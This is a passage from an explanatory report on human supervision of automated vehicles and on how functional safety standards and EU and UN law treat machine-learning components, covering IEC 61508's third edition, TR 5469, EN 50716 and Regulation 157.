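In Tempe, the operator looked down 6 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that someone had to start braking about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time. A warning after she had looked down for 2 seconds would have given her about 2 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, while a warning after 4 seconds would have come too late.

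A monitor can also be wrong about what a driver is looking at. The NTSB found that Ford's system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Designers can require the system to detect such a phone, and to switch off safely if the camera cannot see the driver's eyes. But even a perfect gaze monitor would not have flagged the test-track drivers who crashed while watching the object.

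#### Limits and warnings

A limit on where a system works can prevent some errors without any help from the driver. In 2023, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a turning lorry in Virginia on a rural highway with crossing traffic. A system that could not engage on such roads would have left the driver in control. Tesla's recall instead kept Autopilot available off motorways and made its checks on the driver's attention stricter near traffic controls. Uber's software would engage only on mapped routes, but the operators had to judge whether the weather was suitable.

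Speed can also be a factor. One of the Fords was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB found that at the posted speed limit, its collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

Timed warnings work best for events the car can predict, such as the end of a mapped motorway. The car cannot warn of an error it has not detected, and timed warnings are less useful for obstacles, which may come into sensor range too late. Uber's long-range radar, for example, reached 180 metres, which a car at 70 miles an hour covers in less than 6 seconds, so no software could have used it to give a 10-second warning at that speed.

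#### Training and remote staff

Training can teach people how a system fails, but it wears off and cannot cover faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies and letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift. Bainbridge advises against deliberately making the automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The better the system works, the more training its operators may need, so relying on training is expensive when a car is reliable.

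Remote staff avoid the vigilance problem because they act only when a car sends a request for help. Waymo's staff, for example, answer questions about a confusing scene while the car's software stays in control. This works for a car that can wait, such as one stopped at a blocked road. It would not have helped in Tempe, where the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Remote staff may also answer wrongly because they start without the feel for the situation that Bainbridge's operators took up to half an hour to acquire.

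Many cars may need advice from remote staff at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo said that a surge of requests from its cars delayed the replies and added to congestion. An owner who counts remote staff as a safety measure therefore needs a requirement that covers the busiest hour, and a safe way for every car to wait.

### The case for human supervision

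Accident records make people look worse at catching errors than they are, because they leave out the accidents people prevented. If drivers caught 90% of the Autopilot errors that could have led to frontal crashes, they prevented about 1,900 crashes besides the 211 that happened. If they caught 99%, they prevented about 20,900. The crash reports would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to estimate what share of errors drivers catch.

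People can also respond sensibly to things that no requirement mentions. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though many of their own solutions depend on it. An attentive operator in Tempe could have braked without first deciding whether the woman was a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Moments before each of the two Ford crashes, the driver of another car swerved around the stopped vehicles, although one of these drivers then hit a barrier. On the Lion Air 737 MAX's last flight before the crash, the crew handled a fault that their manual did not describe.

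Uber's operators may have made many such rescues. They told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, which the software's design did not account for. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The pedestrians may have kept out of the way, or the software may have coped, but the operators probably prevented some collisions.

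This is a good reason to keep a person in the car while the software is immature, but it doesn't justify assuming that the person will catch 99 errors in 100. Designers could measure how often the person catches errors by having the car record every takeover with its sensor data. Engineers could then replay each recording to estimate whether the car would have crashed without the driver. Uber already asked operators to mark on a tablet whether a takeover had been critical.

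A large fleet could collect this evidence quickly. At one miss per 100,000 hours, the 299 catches in a row needed to support a 99% rate would take about 30 million hours of driving. Two million cars, each using the system for an hour a day, would reach that total in 15 days.

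## What do standards and laws now allow?

Few laws forbid a learned component in a safety function, but IEC 61508 gives engineers no way to show that a typical deep neural network meets a safety integrity level (SIL). A manufacturer that wants to use such a network must build its own safety case, protect the system with a conventional safety function, or wait for standards that committees are still writing.

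Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires them. The IEC (2025) describes its publications as recommendations for international use. In the European Union (EU), authorities presume that a product built to a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025). Following it gives a manufacturer useful evidence of safety but not this legal presumption.

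### What the 2010 edition advises against

Part 3 of the 2010 edition, which covers software, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of techniques for designing a program's architecture. This technique uses a program to predict or diagnose faults while a system is running and to choose a response. The standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and recommends against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Its description of the technique assumes that engineers can derive the program's rules from the specification, which fits the expert systems of the 1980s better than a trained network.

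At the reactor, the entry would apply to an AI program that noticed a drifting pressure transmitter and corrected its readings. It would not apply to a learned component that decides when to trip, or to an AI tool that writes the trip's program. A team can still use AI for fault correction if it records its reasons and the assessor agrees.

Engineers often read the entry more broadly. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, write that IEC 61508 explicitly recommends against AI algorithms. This overstates the entry, but the standard has a similar effect in practice because its other software techniques assume a specification and a design that people can review.

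### The third edition and its three classes

The votes on the final texts of Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC (2026). At this stage, national committees can only accept or reject a text. Genorma lists Part 1 as still in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. This forecast is rough, because the same timetable listed an earlier vote for 2026, but that vote took place in 2025.

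The 2025 draft sorts software into three technology classes. They come from a technical report known as TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The class depends on the application as well as the technology, so the examples here are only illustrative:

| Class | What engineers can do | Possible example | Treatment in the 2025 draft of Part 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
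| I | Develop and check the software with existing functional safety standards | The readable decision tree that stops a die-casting plant | Covered |
| II | Identify extra properties the software needs, and methods that can establish them | A small collision-avoidance network with provable outputs | Covered only with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | Neither of these | A camera-based pedestrian detector that may miss only 1 conflict in 100,000 | Not covered, apart from the hardware that runs it |

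Under the IEC's draft, a team that has met all the standard's requirements may claim the target failure rate for a safety function, even though nobody can generally calculate the probability of a systematic failure. Teams can make this claim for class I software, as the reactor's engineers did, but not for class III software.

The draft also lets engineers apply a SIL to hardware that runs software of any class, as BSI notes in its summary of the scope. A supplier could therefore sell a SIL 3 computer for running a pedestrian detector. The label would mean that the computer rarely corrupts the detector's calculations, but it would not indicate how often the detector misses a pedestrian.

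The drafts were not fully consistent. BSI's summary of Part 3 lists class III alongside the other two classes, without the condition that Part 1 sets for class II. The summary does not permit the use of class III software, because engineers have to apply Part 3 together with Part 1. The foreword to the draft of Part 3 also limits the draft's AI content to references to outside guidance. The committees may have removed the inconsistency from the final text.

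#### Where this leaves deep networks

Most deep networks that interpret camera images probably belong in class III when a safety function depends on them alone. To put one in class II, a team would need methods that show the network is good enough. Proofs do not yet cover properties such as "finds every pedestrian", reviewers cannot interpret the weights, and testing for very low miss rates takes millions of hours.

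The class also depends on the required reliability. If a detector only had to catch 9 people in 10, about 30 independent encounters without a miss would support the claim with 95% confidence. A team could reasonably argue that the detector was class II for that purpose, although the same detector would be class III if it could miss only 1 person in 100,000. Assessors could also disagree about whether a suitable method exists, and new methods could move an unchanged network from class III to class II.

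### How the AI is used

TR 5469 also sorts AI by how directly it affects a safety function. These examples apply its usage levels to the reactor:

| Level | Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A network decides when to stop the feed |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A network looks for wear in the shut-off valve and informs a technician |
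| B1 | Only in development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the trip's program |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases for engineers to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller adjusts the feed and causes extra overpressures |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A separate computer forecasts product quality |

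The levels matter most for class III software. At level A1, TR 5469 identifies no set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. At level D, the AI needs no functional safety requirements of its own, but engineers have to show that it is separate. If the quality forecast shares a network cable with the trip and can flood it with data, the forecast is no longer at level D.

Level C is the option for a company that wants the benefits of a deep network now. The learned feed controller can belong to any class, provided that the team counts the extra overpressures and the conventional trip can handle them. This arrangement is one of the three uses that TR 5469 covers.

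#### The missing specification

TR 5469 provides information but imposes no requirements, as Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains. The requirements for class II are due in TS 22440, a technical specification that ISO and the IEC are developing. They deleted the original single-document project on 6 May 2024 and registered a new project for the first part the same day. The series now has three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples.

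According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. The comment period for the committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC listing. A technical specification normally needs another vote after that stage. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer engineers with class II software to requirements that are still unpublished.

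Anton Alexeev, who wrote Gofore's article, expects the subject to be ready for detailed rules at about the time an AI app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Alexeev also considers it an open question how much statistical testing is enough. This is one consultant's opinion, but the committees referred to outside guidance, which suggests that they did not think the subject was ready either.

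### Roads, aircraft, railways and machines

Industries differ in how far their standards let developers go:

| Field | Current position on learned components | Status of the main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Developers may use them for perception, with their own safety argument | ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary |
| Aircraft | Regulators are preparing a route for components that stop learning before service | Proposals |
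| Railways | The standard advises against them in functions with a SIL, but allows AI in development tools | Voluntary standard, with a draft amendment |
| Machinery | Developers may use them, with independent assessment for "self-evolving" safety functions | EU law, from January 2027 |

#### Roads

UL 4600, a US standard for automated products first published in April 2020, lists the topics that a safety case must address. Radlak and colleagues note that it recommends no particular technology and sets no minimum performance level. One carmaker could accept a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 100,000, and both could comply if they justified their choices. ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the carmaker. A third edition of ISO 26262, planned for 2027, should adapt the software part to machine learning, according to Kugler Maag's *What to Expect with Version 3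 of ISO 26262*.

A project that China started in September 2026 aims to add numerical limits to an international standard for AI safety in vehicles. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports that experts from China and the United States lead the project jointly, and that others from Germany, France and Japan are taking part. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said in an interview that automated driving may have at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would then divide this allowance among the AI subsystems in different scenarios. The committee may choose a different figure.

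How strict a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours is depends on what counts as a failure. At 25 miles an hour, 10,000 hours is 250,000 miles. Human drivers in RAND's calculation had one reported crash per 526,000 miles, so if a failure meant a reported crash, the limit would allow about twice the human rate. If a failure meant that the car met a situation it could not handle and pulled over safely, the same rate could be very good. The limit is also ten times looser than the highest failure rate that SIL 1 allows for a function in continuous use.

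A carmaker can test whether its cars meet a target this loose. By the zero-failure rule, 30,000 hours without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence, and 100 cars running day and night would reach that total in less than two weeks. Dividing the allowance among subsystems is harder, because engineers would need to know how often an error in one subsystem makes the whole car fail.

#### Aircraft

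The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is introducing machine learning in stages. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA turned this work into a formal proposal for public comment. The proposal does not yet give manufacturers an approved route to certification.

EASA's approach, called learning assurance, uses evidence about the training data, the training process and the model's performance on new data. This evidence replaces the part of ordinary software assurance that traces each line of code to a requirement. The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are drafting a process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, with a similar purpose. Both efforts start with components that developers train and then freeze, so the version in the aircraft is the one they tested.

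The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours still applies to the aircraft as a whole, whether a valve or a neural network causes the failure. Neural networks that advise pilots are therefore a more practical starting point than ones that control the aircraft, provided that designers do not assume, as Boeing did with MCAS, that pilots will catch every error.

#### Railways

The European railway software standard, EN 50716, advises against machine learning in functions with a safety integrity level (SIL). A draft amendment keeps this advice, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, sent the draft out for comment in April 2026, with a deadline of 26 June.

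The draft lists four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving. Training data may be incomplete or inaccurate, nobody can analyse the trained software, it may have learned the wrong function, and small deliberate changes to its input may cause it to make errors. According to the draft, a learned component also contains a good deal of ordinary software. The program that runs the model, the training algorithm and the platform underneath would still have to meet the usual requirements for the function's SIL.

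Railways can adopt this caution more easily than carmakers can, because signals and track sensors can show whether the line ahead is clear, while a car has to recognise whatever is in front of it.

The draft amendment covers AI as a development tool in much more detail. EN 50716 puts tools into three classes by the harm their errors could do. The lowest class includes text editors, the middle includes testing tools that might overlook a fault, and the highest includes tools whose output becomes part of the finished program. Under the draft, AI can appear in all three. For the train door, an AI tool could draft tests or write the rule against opening while the train is moving, but engineers would still have to check the result under the existing rules.

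AI tools also create a record-keeping problem. The operator may need to change the door software 15 years later, when the cloud service that generated it has closed or switched to a new model. The engineers could not then regenerate the old program to see what their change affected. The draft therefore advises teams to record the versions of models and data, and to consider keeping local copies.

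#### Machinery

The IEC published a new consolidated version of IEC 62061, the machinery standard, in March 2026 (IEC, 2026). The standard leaves the design of complex programmable parts to IEC 61508, so the same three classes apply to a machine builder's learned safety component. The more important change for machinery is in EU law.

### What the law requires

#### EU machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A manufacturer that sells such a component, or a machine with such a system built in, must have an independent body assess it, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard.

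The regulation's wording leaves some doubt about whether a component that learned from data but no longer changes needs independent assessment. "Self-evolving" suggests learning during use. However, the reasons given for the assessment include the opacity of these systems and their dependence on data, and a pedestrian detector that no longer changes has both features. A cautious manufacturer would therefore plan for the assessment.

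The regulation also requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and movement space, to be correctable at all times, and to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Engineers can implement the first requirement as an ordinary safety function. For example, a robot arm could learn any path as long as a conventional controller kept it inside a fixed area.

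#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI system that is a safety component counts as high-risk if EU product law requires an independent assessment of the product. For example, a lift might use a camera system based on machine learning to stop its doors closing on people. The supplier would have to manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep logs and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, though the act doesn't specify a figure for accuracy.

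The act also requires designers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. In the trial with 44 doctors, training of this kind did not stop wrong advice from lowering their scores, so meeting this duty would not show that supervisors catch most errors.

Under the revised timetable, these duties apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They apply from 2 December 2027 to AI on the act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in road traffic control and in water, gas and electricity supply. The duties mostly don't apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains, but the European Commission must take the act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those industries.

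#### UN vehicle rules

UN vehicle regulations bind carmakers in countries that apply them, including EU members and Japan. The United States does not use this system, and its carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. UN rules mostly specify how the car must behave and do not prescribe whether its software is learned or written by hand.

Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It requires the car to monitor the driver and escalate its warnings. Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane and let the driver look away. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must stop itself, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request.

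The original text of Regulation 157, from 2020, contains a precise requirement for another vehicle that cuts in. If the other driver has been visibly changing lanes for at least 0.72 seconds and holds a steady, slower speed, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever:

*time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s*

The first term is the time the car needs if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a delay before braking. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second, it must avoid any collision more than 1.18 seconds away, or about 12 metres. The text also requires the car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses directly in front of it at up to 5 km/h. A tester can check both rules on a track, even though neither defines a vehicle or a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

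Meeting these rules does not show how rarely a car would fail on real roads. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles addresses this more directly, with an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Such deaths are too rare for carmakers to show they meet the limit by driving alone, so they also have to use simulation, track tests and audits. The UN has been preparing wider rules for automated driving on a similar basis, and its expert group approved a text in January 2026. The text requires a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring once the cars are on the road.

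### Prescribed methods or a safety case?

Standards committees disagree about how much to prescribe. A prescriptive standard lists the techniques a team should use at each safety integrity level. A goal-based standard states what the team has to show and lets it choose the evidence.

Radlak and colleagues argue for keeping the structure of ISO 26262. Engineers have used its terms since 2011, and a learned component has to work alongside ordinary software that already follows it. A separate standard for machine learning would take years to agree and might contradict existing ones. Their proposal therefore places the new activities, such as checks on data, inside the documents that ISO 26262 already requires. This would make projects easier to audit, but the proposal does not set the minimum performance levels a carmaker needs to decide whether a detector is good enough.

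Lists of techniques also go out of date. The 2010 entry on fault correction described one kind of AI, and engineers were still applying it to a very different kind a decade later. A list is most useful when its techniques have been linked to good results over long experience. Bishop doubted that link even for ordinary software, and nobody has a long record of using deep networks in functions with a SIL.

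A safety case can deal with new technology, but the company that wants approval usually writes it and chooses the evidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire and had left about 40% of the hazards it listed unresolved. The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

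The two approaches overlap more than their supporters suggest. Radlak and colleagues note that a team can omit a step of ISO 26262 if it gives a sufficient argument, while UL 4600 prescribes the topics that every safety case must cover.

For deep networks, it is better to prescribe the test and leave the techniques open. Regulation 157 does this for a vehicle that cuts in, since the carmaker can use any software that avoids the collision. A regulator could do the same for a pedestrian detector by defining a miss and setting the highest acceptable miss rate for each group of people and the number of independent encounters in the test. Somebody other than the carmaker would choose the encounters and keep them secret until the software was final. The carmaker could no longer set its own pass mark, though it would still need a safety case for the situations the test left out.
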